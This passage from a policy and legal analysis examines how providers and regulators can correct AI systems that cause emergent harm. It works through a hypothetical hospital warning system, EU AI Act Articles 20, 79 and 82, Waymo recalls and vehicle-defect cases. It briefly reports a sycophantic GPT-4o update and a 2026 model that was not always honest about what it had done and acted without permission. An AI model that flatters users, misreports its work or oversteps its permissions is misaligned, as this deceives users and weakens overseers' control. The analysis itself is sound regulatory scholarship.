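Some failures do not fit any of the three categories. Babic and colleagues describe a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 of them are ill, the estimate is wrong. No doctor would see this in a single case, and a system of individual reports has no place to record it. The same is true of drift and of errors that fall mainly on one group, and therefore of the hospital system's failure.

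Under one proposal, manufacturers would report every three months on significant changes to their training data and to the conditions in which people use the device. These reports could also cover performance in different groups. For the hospital system, the second quarterly report would show sensitivity well below 80% in the affected group, and nobody would have to identify an injured patient or decide what counts as an incident. This would work only if the report included results for that group.

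Regulators would need staff to read the results. If manufacturers reported every quarter on all 823 devices, the FDA would receive about 3,300 reports a year, compared with 943 over the study's 14 years. Many manufacturers would have nothing to report, since most medical AI is locked. If the others used a standard table with one row for each group and version, a computer could pick out the largest declines for staff to read first.

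## Choosing a correction when no faulty part can be found

A provider that has reported a harm still has to reduce it. Some repairs require engineers to know what went wrong, but several other corrections do not. In the hospital example, the provider can restore the version that missed fewer patients in the harmed group without learning why later versions miss more.

### Corrections that need no diagnosis

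| Correction | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop further learning | Users lose the gains from later updates, and the system slowly goes out of date | The current version is already harmful |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Users lose the improvements made since then | The old version no longer runs, or no longer suits the people it serves |
| Restrict users or uses | People outside the limits lose the service | Nobody can tell in advance which cases are dangerous |
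| Change the alert threshold | More false alarms, or more missed cases | Staff start to ignore alerts |
| Add human review | Staff time | Reviewers defer to the software or make their own mistakes |
| Warn users | Extra work for users | Users do not see the warning or cannot act on it |
| Withdraw the system | Everyone loses its benefits | Whatever replaces it is worse |

Stopping the monthly updates is the easiest step, but the existing harm continues. If the provider had stopped them when the cumulative-sum chart signaled an alarm in the fourth month, the system would still have missed about seven more patients in the group each month than it did at launch.

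Human review takes a lot of staff time because missed patients are hard to find. If the system wrongly alerts staff to 10% of the patients who stay well, as in the earlier example, about 17,300 patients a month get no alert, and 191 of them deteriorate. A nurse would have to check about 90 charts to find one of those 191. Solaiman also warns that medical professionals may rely too heavily on AI and set aside their own judgement, in which case their review adds little.

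Withdrawing the system would do far more harm here than the updates have. If its alerts prevent deterioration in half of the patients it catches, and staff have no other way to spot those patients, switching it off would mean about 400 more patients deteriorating each month, compared with about five harmed by the updates.

A repair aimed at the cause can avoid most of these drawbacks. If engineers confirmed that the model misreads high kidney test results, for example, they could correct that and keep the gains for everyone else. But finding the cause might take months, and they might settle on the wrong one. The provider can usually limit the harm first with a correction that needs no diagnosis, then look for the cause.

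### The duty to correct in Article 20

EU law does not make providers wait for a diagnosis either. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not conform with the AI Act to immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers and others in the supply chain. This duty has been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*.

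"Reason to consider" is an objective test, so a provider whose own monthly figures show 60% sensitivity in one group has reason to consider that something is wrong, even if nobody there has read them. Rolling the system back to an earlier version could restore conformity even if nobody has explained why sensitivity fell. A warning is not one of the listed actions, though a provider might argue that narrowing the system's intended use has the same effect as a repair.

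However, harm alone does not trigger the duty to correct. The provider in our example would have to correct the system only if the fall to 60% made it non-conforming by breaching one of the Act's requirements. The most likely breach is of Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. A regulator could argue that a doubling of misses in one group is plainly inconsistent performance. The provider could reply that average sensitivity has risen and that the Act sets no minimum for each group. As with reporting, the provider's position is weaker if its documentation promised a level of sensitivity for every group.

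Article 20(2) covers systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Once the provider knows of the risk, it must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer who reported it if there was one, and inform the authorities. Article 20(2) does not itself require a correction, and it requires the provider to describe "the nature of the non-compliance", which implies that every risky system breaks a rule. If a system meets every requirement and still harms people, Article 20 therefore requires the provider to investigate and notify the authorities, but does not clearly require it to correct the system. The next section covers what an authority can order in that situation.

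### The options for the hospital system

The provider can do more than keep the six-month version or restore the old one, and the table compares six options. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the harmed group makes up 5% of the patients who stay well, as it does of those who deteriorate, and that each version wrongly alerts staff to 10% of patients who stay well. The figures for a lower threshold are rough because they are also based on the assumption that risk scores follow bell curves.

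| Option | Caught in the group (of 50) | Caught elsewhere (of 950) | Total caught | False alarms a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the six-month version | 30 | 779 | 809 | 1,900 |
| Roll back for everyone | 40 | 760 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Use the old version for the group only | 40 | 779 | 819 | 1,900 |
| Lower the threshold for the group only | 40 | 779 | 819 | About 2,040 |
| Run both versions and alert if either does | At least 40 | At least 779 | At least 819 | 1,900 to 3,800 |
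| Lower the threshold for everyone | 40 | About 890 | About 930 | About 4,600 |

Restoring the old version for everyone catches ten more patients a month in the group but 19 fewer elsewhere. Restoring it only for the group catches the extra ten without losing the 19, but the software must be able to identify who belongs to the group.

Identifying the affected patients may be easy if they share a kidney disease, because the hospital has the diagnosis on file and already uses it in their care. But some patients will arrive without a diagnosis, and if one in five does, the correction recovers about eight of the ten missed cases. If the provider found the group through a statistical search, there may be no simple description of its members that hospital staff could use at the bedside.

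If the patients share an ethnicity, the law may prevent the software from choosing a version on that basis. The software would need ethnicity data for as long as patients kept arriving, but the amended AI Act requires deleting that data once the bias is corrected. Equality law might also prohibit sorting patients this way, even for their benefit.

Lowering the threshold for the group raises the same identification problem and adds about 140 false alarms a month, or 14 for each extra patient caught. If these were spread over 40 hospitals, each would get three or four a month, which most wards could handle, but if ten specialist hospitals treated the whole group, each would get about 14 a month.

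The provider can avoid sorting patients by running both versions for everyone and alerting staff when either one crosses its threshold. The number of false alarms depends on how often the two versions are wrong about the same people, which the provider can check on past cases. The provider would also have to maintain two models, and the old one would go out of date. Where this option works, a provider will find it harder to argue that using ethnicity data is strictly necessary, as the Act requires.

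In theory, lowering the threshold for everyone catches the most patients, but it also raises the number of alerts from about 2,700 a month to about 5,600. If the extra alerts led staff to ignore one real alert in eight, the whole gain would disappear. The hospitals presumably chose the original threshold with their staffing in mind, so they should be wary of this option unless they can add nurses.

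### Total harm or harm to the worst-off group

If the provider can't identify the group, and running both versions produces too many false alarms, it has to choose between the six-month version and the old one. Which it should choose depends on whose harm counts.

If every missed patient counts equally, the provider should keep the six-month version, because it misses nine fewer people a month. A rollback would leave 19 patients outside the group without an alert. They are just as ill as the ten inside it, and a more even distribution of errors would not help them.

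If the worst-off group takes priority, the provider should roll back. A deteriorating patient in the group has a 40% chance of getting no alert from the six-month version, compared with 20% from the old one. For a patient outside the group, the chance is 18% now and would be 20% after a rollback. Rolling back would therefore lower the risk by 20 percentage points for patients in the group and raise it by 2 for the others. The group's members also never agreed to bear a higher risk for an improvement that benefited only other patients.

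Most people would probably accept neither rule in its pure form. A rule based only on the worst-off group would require a rollback even if it prevented ten misses in that group and caused 190 elsewhere. A compromise is to give extra weight to misses in the group. In our example, rollback is better if one miss inside the group counts as more than 1.9 misses outside it (19 divided by 10). At a weight of three, the provider would roll back there but not in the case with 190 misses elsewhere.

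No calculation can supply the weight, so the monitoring plan should set it in advance. The sample plan was stricter, and never allowed gains for other patients to excuse a missed trigger. This rule is sensible for the first few weeks, because it gives the provider a strong incentive to find an option that avoids the trade-off. But keeping it permanently could mean giving up large gains for other patients.

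### OpenAI's rollback of a flattering update

OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how quickly a company can correct a system it does not yet understand. According to OpenAI, it finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and monitored early use, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. They began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

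Four days after starting the rollback, OpenAI could offer only an early assessment of the causes. It had released the update because test results were good, although some expert testers had doubts.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases so that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the trial figures looked good. It also started adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, planned to offer volunteers an early trial in some cases, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also listed changes to training methods and system prompts.

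OpenAI's account does not include a measurement of how much the restored version flattered people. The company had no launch test for sycophancy at the time, so the older version had presumably never passed one either. A rollback returns users to an earlier version that may also have been harmful, though less so.

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped a new model before release. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The hospital system's six-month version has a similar mix of gains and losses.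 Blocking such a version deprives users of the gains, but nobody has to find and help the people it would have harmed.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Knowing the cause does not guarantee a successful repair. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, but in autumn 2025 some Waymo robotaxis stopped and then drove on too soon. Waymo traced the error to a 20 August software release that changed how its cars predicted other road users' movements (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo had long programmed its cars to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car was blocking the school bus and moved the car.

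Engineers identified the behaviour in October. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and decided in December to file a formal recall. It knew of 12 related citations, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions.

Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, by its own count, recorded 19 violations, five of them after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said it had updated the software. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until the 17th. A 20th citation on 1 December is stronger evidence, because Waymo had by then told the district that the problem was solved. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

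*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a different failure on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Human review had been added to the system for this kind of doubt, but the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

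Waymo's recall report counts only citations related to the behaviour its engineers had diagnosed. The fix may have worked perfectly by that measure, but Waymo's cars still passed stopped school buses in Austin, which was what parents there cared about.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most incidents occurred after November 2025. Austin's figures up to January do not show this, since 14 of the 23 incidents came before Waymo's letter, so NHTSA is presumably counting later incidents or other cities. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the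 summer, and a citation depends on a person or camera catching the violation.

Waymo could have reduced the school bus violations at any point without diagnosing their cause. Districts in Austin and Atlanta asked it not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Pausing service for a few hours each school day would have cost the company some fares but prevented most of the violations.

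### Restricting robotaxis in 2026

Waymo did restrict its service in two later cases. In one, on 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and drove in. The water swept it into a creek, according to The Next Web. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where fast roads were more likely to flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes this restriction as an interim remedy and says Waymo was still developing a final one.

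A month later another empty car drove onto a flooded road, this time in Atlanta. The storm had flooded the streets before the National Weather Service issued its flash flood warning. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that Waymo then halted service in five cities and planned to watch the weather and roads before resuming. The earlier restriction had been too narrow because it depended on knowing where floods were likely. Halting service was cruder and more disruptive, but it did not require a forecast for each road.

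In the other case, six robotaxis in Phoenix drove past closure signs into motorway construction zones in April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo limited motorway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed motorway driving from 25 June.

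The earlier mitigation had dealt with the kind of closure that caused trouble in Phoenix, but cars could enter a construction zone in other ways. Waymo's second rule for lifting the restriction was better because it required an explanation. A measured target, such as no entries in a set number of test drives past construction zones, would have improved the rule further, but the recall report does not mention one.

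Waymo could act within hours in both cases because it owns and operates every affected car. The hospital provider depends on 40 customers to act, and a company that sells software to the public may not know who uses it.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls of medical AI are uncommon and slow. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 (4.8%), a median of 458 days, or about 15 months, after authorisation. A provider that retrained monthly would have released about 15 versions by then.

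The researchers compared recalls with the clinical evidence available for each device:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled, but they may have differed in other ways, so the researchers modelled the time to recall and adjusted for more than 30 factors. After this adjustment, missing study information was associated with a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1 (no difference). The researchers still list it as a risk factor because they required only an 80% probability that the effect was real. The finding is suggestive, but weaker than the paper's summary implies.

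Recalls were much more clearly associated with hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. Many of the 43 recalls may therefore have had little to do with AI. The most commonly reported problems among recalled devices involved how people used them, and affected 12 devices. Recalls could themselves account for some of the reported problems, because manufacturers often publish a safety notice when they recall a device, and the study counted such notices as evidence of problems.

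Ren and colleagues also searched both the FDA's incident report database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Manufacturers evidently learn of many problems in other ways, such as their own testing, so an authority that relied on public reports would miss about half of the devices that later needed a recall. The study did not examine whether the recalls solved the problems.

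### Checking that a correction worked

Before making the change, the provider should write down a target that describes the harm and leaves out the suspected cause. For the hospital system, the target could be sensitivity of at least 75% in the affected group, within 5 points of the launch version. "No further errors from the kidney readings" would be a poor target, because the system could meet it and still miss the same patients for another reason.

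The provider also needs a target because figures often improve by themselves. Suppose the group's true sensitivity is still 80%, but by chance it measures 66% one month. The next month will probably look better whatever the provider does, and a useless correction will seem to have worked. The provider can guard against this by judging the correction only on new cases, by running old cases through both versions, or by withholding the correction from some hospitals for a time, as in the randomised rollback described earlier.

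The length of the follow-up period depends on how common the harm is and how small a remaining problem the provider needs to detect. With 50 cases a month in the group, three months are enough to distinguish 80% sensitivity from 60%, with less than a 1% chance of error either way. The provider needs about 400 cases, or eight months, to be reasonably sure that sensitivity is above 75%. It can get an earlier answer by running the corrected system on 400 past cases, then use the follow-up to check that the result holds on the wards.

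Waymo's school-bus citations show the same problem with rare events. The 12 related citations came over 51 days, or about one every four days. At that rate, there would have been about a 5% chance of going 13 days without one, so two weeks without a citation during term would have been good evidence that the fix had some effect. Showing that it had cut the rate by 90% would have taken about four months without a citation.

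Corrections can also move harm to other people. After a full rollback, the provider should expect about 19 more misses a month outside the group and look for another problem if there are many more. After lowering a threshold, it should track false alarms and how quickly nurses respond to real ones. Waymo had a good reason to program its cars to move away from priority vehicles, so anyone checking the school-bus fix should also check whether more cars now block buses or ambulances.

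The provider's last decision is when to let the system learn again. Retraining on the same records with the same method will probably reproduce the harm, so learning should resume only when the group has met the target throughout the agreed period and a new version has passed the 400-case test against the launch version. If engineers have found the cause, they should add a test for it. Otherwise, the provider can still try different training data or settings and keep only a version that passes for every listed group.

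Releasing the new version to a few hospitals first is worthwhile, but it mainly catches obvious faults, because those hospitals would see too few patients from the harmed group to show whether the problem had returned. The test on past cases therefore has to be the main check for that.

If no new version passes, the system stays locked at the restored version, which catches 80% of patients in every group but will slowly go out of date as patients and treatments change. The provider should set a date to review that choice, perhaps after six months, because the restored version may no longer be the safer option by then.

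## When authorities can order a correction without a proven defect

A provider may refuse to correct a harmful system, especially if the system meets every applicable rule. American vehicle law, European medicines law and the EU AI Act all allow an authority to order a correction without finding a fault in the product, but each requires the authority to prove something else.

### The truck wheels that broke

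The leading American decision is *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually known as *Wheels*, from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The case concerned about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years, which General Motors (GM) had fitted with a three-piece wheel that sometimes broke. In September 1968 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader told the federal road safety agency, now NHTSA, about an accident in which a broken wheel had injured someone.

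GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with camper bodies, while the agency's engineers suspected a manufacturing fault. In 1969 GM warned owners about overloading, then offered free replacement wheels for the roughly 50,000 trucks with campers or other special bodies. In November 1970 the agency ordered GM to tell the remaining owners that their wheels were defective. GM refused, and the government sued.

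The government produced sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 broken wheels, but did not try to prove what was wrong with the metal. A statistician estimated that contacting every owner known to have reported a failure would have brought the total to 1,503, still fewer than one in 500 of the 810,000 wheels. In 1974 the trial judge ruled for the government without a trial, holding that a large number of failures was a defect "regardless of the cause" and that GM's only defence would have been to show that the failures had not happened.

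The appeal court kept part of this reasoning. The law's definition of a defect included a defect in "performance", so the government could rely entirely on how the wheels had performed, without identifying an engineering or manufacturing failure. But the court still considered the cause. Congress had wanted to protect people from *unreasonable* risks, and the judges thought nobody would call a wheel defective if it collapsed under four times its specified load. They held that a vehicle or part has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation.

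Normal operation includes careless use that the manufacturer should expect. GM's own lawyer had said everybody knew that people sometimes overload trucks. But failures do not count if they result from ordinary ageing and wear, such as a worn tyre or a burnt-out bulb, or from abuse or neglect that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen, which the court called gross abuse.

The burden of proof shifts during the case:

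1. The government shows a significant number of failures and rules out age and wear. If the part should last as long as the vehicle, as a wheel should, the number of failures is enough.
2. The court then presumes that the failures happened in normal operation.
3. The manufacturer has to prove that gross abuse caused them. A few examples of abused trucks will not help it if a significant number of other failures remain.

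A "significant" number of failures means more than a trivial number, but it need not be a large share of the total. A court considers how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how much the vehicle's safety depends on the part.

The appeal court sent the case back for a possible trial because some of the government's statements described heavily loaded trucks, including one with a total weight of 9,700 lb. The correct limit for these trucks was between 5,500 and 6,700 lb, depending on the tyres. But the plate GM had fixed to every truck gave a maximum of 7,500 lb, so GM might have struggled to argue that moderate overloading was unforeseeable.

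### The cars that skidded

NHTSA lost when it tried to extend this approach to skidding. It believed that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 X-cars locked too early when drivers braked, which can make a car spin. By February 1985 it had more than 4,000 complaints it was prepared to classify as probable cases. Twelve experienced drivers each testified that their car had swerved or spun more than once during moderate braking. After 113 days in court, the trial judge found for GM, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed the decision in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988).

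*United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the trial judgment from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, explains why skids were harder to use as evidence than broken wheels. A wheel locks whenever the braking force exceeds the tyre's grip, which can happen even when every part is working as designed. NHTSA therefore had to show that the wheels locked *prematurely*, in conditions where a sound car's wheels would not. Drivers could not judge this reliably, because a skid also depends on the road, the tyres and the steering. Of the reported skids, 82.5% happened on wet, snowy or icy roads.

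NHTSA also argued that X-cars attracted far more complaints than other cars. But in January 1983 it had given television networks film of an X-car spinning out of control, without mentioning that it had told the driver not to correct the skid. About 53 million people saw the film, and in the next two weeks GM and NHTSA received more reports of skidding than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast, they had received 124 complaints about the 611,651 cars that GM never recalled, a rate similar to those for models that NHTSA had investigated without finding a defect.

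Test results weakened NHTSA's case the most. The two sides tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars and found that the X-cars were no more likely to lock their rear wheels. Nobody could reproduce the incidents drivers had described or find an engineering cause for them.

The D.C. Circuit held that when the evidence is circumstantial, a judge may count the lack of an explanation for the skids against NHTSA. It did not require the agency to explain them, nor did it rule out proving a defect from complaints alone. Throughout the case, NHTSA also had the burden of persuading the court that a defect was the more likely cause, whereas in *Wheels* GM would have had to prove that gross abuse was to blame.

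GM had also shown that X-cars were involved in fewer accidents than various rival models. NHTSA replied that overall accident figures could hide a rare problem. The appeal court considered this argument substantial but did not rule on it. The hospital system's overall figures hide harm in the same way.

### Applying the two cases to software

A wheel that breaks on the road has plainly failed, but a skid counts as a failure only if a sound car would have kept its grip in the same conditions. Most errors by AI systems are more like skids, because proving a defect requires a comparison with how a sound system would have performed. The hospital system now misses fewer patients in total than it did at launch, so an authority could not have proved a defect by counting missed patients alone.

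Unlike NHTSA, the authority could rerun the same event with a different version. The replay described earlier would give it strong evidence that the launch version was better for the harmed group, even if nobody knew why.

The choice of comparison may decide the case. The judges in the X-car case compared GM's cars with other companies' cars. If rival warning systems also caught only 60% of these patients, the provider could argue that its product was no worse than theirs. The authority's best answer would be that the provider's own system caught 80% at launch.

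The authority should also specify which versions it considers defective. GM's records showed that some X-car brake configurations drew more complaints than others, but the government claimed the whole model year was defective and did not try to prove that only the earlier configurations were.

*Wheels* gives some support for finding a defect when a system harms only one group. The D.C. Circuit noted that the same part could be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because people use the cars differently. By similar reasoning, an authority could find the hospital system defective for patients with a particular kidney disease and acceptable for everyone else.

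The exclusions in *Wheels* have rough equivalents in software. A hospital that used the system on children against clear instructions might be committing gross abuse. A nurse who ignores alerts after many false alarms is closer to an owner who overloads a truck.

The provider of a locked system has a weak argument if it compares a slow decline in accuracy to tyre wear when hospitals cannot see the decline and nobody has told them when to replace the product. The argument fails completely in our example because the provider's own updates caused the decline.

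In a bulletin on automated driving, NHTSA (2016) applied both decisions to software. It said it can find a defect from a performance record without knowing the root cause, and may compare failure rates with those of similar vehicles. It added that failing to provide secure updates may itself be a defect if the software should last as long as the vehicle and the failure creates a safety risk. The bulletin is not binding and covers only vehicles. The FDA can also order a recall of a medical device without identifying a fault, if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm.

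An authority may not have to wait for injuries before ordering a correction either. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) concerned a steering part that broke in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. GM argued that the part broke only during low-speed manoeuvres, and its expert estimated a less than 1% chance of even one death in the cars' remaining years. The court still found an unreasonable risk, because GM had sold six times as many replacement parts for these cars as for models from adjacent years, and drivers lost control of the car when the part broke.

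Judge Harold Leventhal, who wrote the *Wheels* opinion, disagreed in part and would have ordered a new trial. But he thought GM could not rely on the small number of complaints, because it could have collected data on failures through its dealers. The same criticism would apply to a provider that never checked its results by group and then told an authority that no hospital had complained.

### Medicines whose risks outweigh their benefits

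Medicines regulators can act against a product that its manufacturer made exactly as intended. Under Article 116 of the EU's main directive on medicines, Directive 2001/83/EC, national authorities must suspend, revoke or vary a medicine's authorisation if they consider that:

- it is harmful
- it does not work
- its risks outweigh its benefits
- its composition differs from what the manufacturer declared

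Only the last of these resembles a manufacturing defect.

In January 2010 the European Medicines Agency used this kind of reasoning when it recommended suspending sibutramine, a weight-loss drug. In a trial of about 10,000 people, 11.4% of those on the drug had a heart attack, a stroke or another serious cardiovascular event, compared with 10.0% of those on placebo. Of every 1,000 people on the drug, roughly 114 had such an event, about 14 more than on placebo, and nobody could say which of them would have stayed well without it. The agency decided that this risk outweighed the modest weight loss.

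The decision was open to criticism because most people in the trial had heart disease, and doctors were not supposed to prescribe sibutramine to such patients. The agency replied that people who need to lose weight often have an increased risk of heart disease anyway. Its argument was based on how doctors would use the drug in practice, much as the reasoning in *Wheels* was based on how owners actually loaded their trucks.

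This test works less well for a product that gets worse but remains useful. If alerts prevent deterioration half the time, as in the earlier examples, the six-month version of the hospital system still prevents it in about 15 patients in the harmed group each month. Compared with having no warning system, its benefits outweigh its risks even for the patients the updates harmed.

An authority would do better to compare the current version with the earlier one and change the conditions of use. Medicines regulators can make this sort of change by varying an authorisation. But the authority would need to avoid simply excluding the harmed group, since those patients would then get no alerts.

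### What Articles 79 and 82 require

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The definition of risk comes from the EU's 2019 law on market surveillance and covers products that could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for their intended purpose or in foreseeable use.

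The authority then checks whether the system meets all the Act's requirements, paying particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. If it finds a breach, it must order the company to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days, or less if the authority or another EU product law sets a shorter deadline. If the company does not do enough, the authority takes provisional measures to restrict or prohibit the system, according to *Article 79*, the European Commission's summary of the provision.

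Under Article 79, the authority can order a correction without finding a faulty component, but it must find that a rule was broken. As with Article 20, the provider in the hospital example might successfully argue that no rule was broken.

Article 82 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. The authority must first complete the evaluation under Article 79 and consult the national body that protects fundamental rights. It can then require the company to take all appropriate measures so that the system "no longer presents that risk", and it may set a deadline. This power fills much of the gap that Article 20 leaves for compliant systems.

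The provider must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, including those outside the country whose authority gave the order. That country must inform the Commission and the other member states. The Commission then decides whether the order was justified and may propose other measures, according to the European Commission's *Article 82*.

Article 82 does not specify how serious a risk has to be. The most sensible reading is that the limit in Article 79 also applies here, so only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable count. Otherwise an authority could object to almost any warning system, since all of them miss some patients. For the same reason, an order should require something the provider can achieve, such as restoring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points of the launch version, because no provider can guarantee that its system will never miss a kidney patient.

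### When these powers apply

Articles 79 and 82 of the EU AI Act have formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, so the postponement described earlier delays it in practice until 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act covers more than high-risk systems. An authority can already use it if a system presents a risk and breaks a rule that is in force. The Act names the ban on certain AI practices as one such rule.

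The exemption for systems already on the market, described earlier, covers both articles. The recitals to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment, apply the exemption to a system's type and model, not just to individual copies. A hospital that bought the warning system in 2030 could therefore receive an exempt product if the provider had sold the first copy in 2027 and never significantly changed the design.

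Article 82 also does not cover some of the clearest cases of emergent harm, because it applies only to high-risk systems. A general chatbot that starts to flatter its users is usually not high-risk, and neither is software that sets petrol prices. To order a correction, an authority would have to find that such a product had broken a specific rule in the AI Act or another law.

Article 74(4) of the Act sets aside Articles 79 to 83 for products such as medical devices if the law on those products already has equivalent procedures with the same aim. For health risks from the hospital system, an authority would therefore probably use the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. Article 95 of that regulation lets the authority order corrective action when a device presents an unacceptable risk.

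Device law may suit this case better. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. Although the six-month version does far more good than harm overall, an authority could argue that if the provider can identify the harmed group, it must use the old version for them, since this would not make other patients worse off.

### The hospital system under each test

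The vehicle and medicine rules do not apply to the hospital system, but their tests show what an authority would have to prove under similar rules.

| Test | What the authority must show | The provider's best answer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recalls | A significant number of failures in normal operation | Every warning system misses some patients, and rivals do no better | A good case if replay shows that the launch version was better |
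| EU medicines | The product is harmful or its risks outweigh its benefits | The system prevents about 400 patients a month from deteriorating | Withdrawal is unlikely, but a change in the conditions of use is possible |
| AI Act, Article 79 | A risk and a breach of the Act | Average sensitivity has risen, and no rule sets a minimum for each group | Uncertain, unless the provider promised a minimum for each group |
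| AI Act, Article 82 | An unacceptable risk despite compliance | Any correction would harm more patients than it helps | A good case if the provider can identify the group, and a weaker one if it cannot |

The last row depends on which corrections are available. If the only option is to restore the old version for everyone, an authority could still order it, but would have to defend giving priority to the worst-off group. An order that makes nobody worse off is much easier to justify.

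### Whether companies can know what an authority wants

Companies can reasonably object that these powers leave them unsure what to do. A provider might meet every written requirement, pass every test before release, and still receive an order under Article 82. American vehicle makers have long faced similar uncertainty. In 1973 the agency declined to adopt a rule defining a safety-related defect, and said that what counted as one depended on the facts of each case. Two years later, the *Wheels* court rejected both the government's definition and GM's, and wrote its own.

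The usual reply is that thresholds and burdens of proof limit what authorities can demand. NHTSA lost its case over the X-cars despite having more than 4,000 complaints. Under EU market surveillance law, an authority must give reasons for an order and, except in urgent cases, allow the company at least ten working days to respond before issuing it.

In *Artegodan* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance annulled European Commission decisions ordering the withdrawal of several appetite suppressants, mainly because the Commission lacked the power to make them. The court added that an authority withdrawing a medicine needs solid evidence that raises reasonable doubts about its safety or effectiveness, but does not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty. A new view about how to judge effectiveness, without new data, was not enough.

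These limits protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they are less useful to an engineer deciding whether to release an update. "Significant" and "reasonable and acceptable" will have a definite meaning only after authorities and courts have decided some cases, and none have been decided under Article 82 yet. EU laws on lifts and pressure equipment contain similar clauses, but a compliant lift that is still dangerous is usually easier to recognise than harm to one group of patients that shows up only in statistics.

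For some systems, a company can replace the vague standard with a definite one. The European Union has made the AI Office solely responsible for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, though not for medical devices. If the office investigates a suspected breach, the company can offer commitments, which the office may make binding. For example, the developer of an assistant with stored memory might promise to suspend the memory feature if unsafe answers to a fixed set of requests exceed an agreed rate. If the office made that promise binding, it could enforce it and fine the developer for breaking it without showing what caused the unsafe answers.

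The safeguards also take time. More than six years passed between Nader's letter and the appeal court's decision in *Wheels*, and GM could still have a trial after that. A provider that retrains monthly would have released more than 70 versions in that time.

In 1974 Congress allowed the agency to order a provisional warning to owners while a case continued, but owners often ignore a warning if they have to pay for the repair. The D.C. Circuit cited a Senate report that about 75% of owners responded to recalls when the manufacturer paid, compared with 7.6% in one case where GM refused to pay. For an adaptive system, a temporary order to restore an earlier version would protect people better than a warning, and the provider could undo the change within days if the authority turned out to be wrong.

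## When injured people can be compensated without proof of a specific defect

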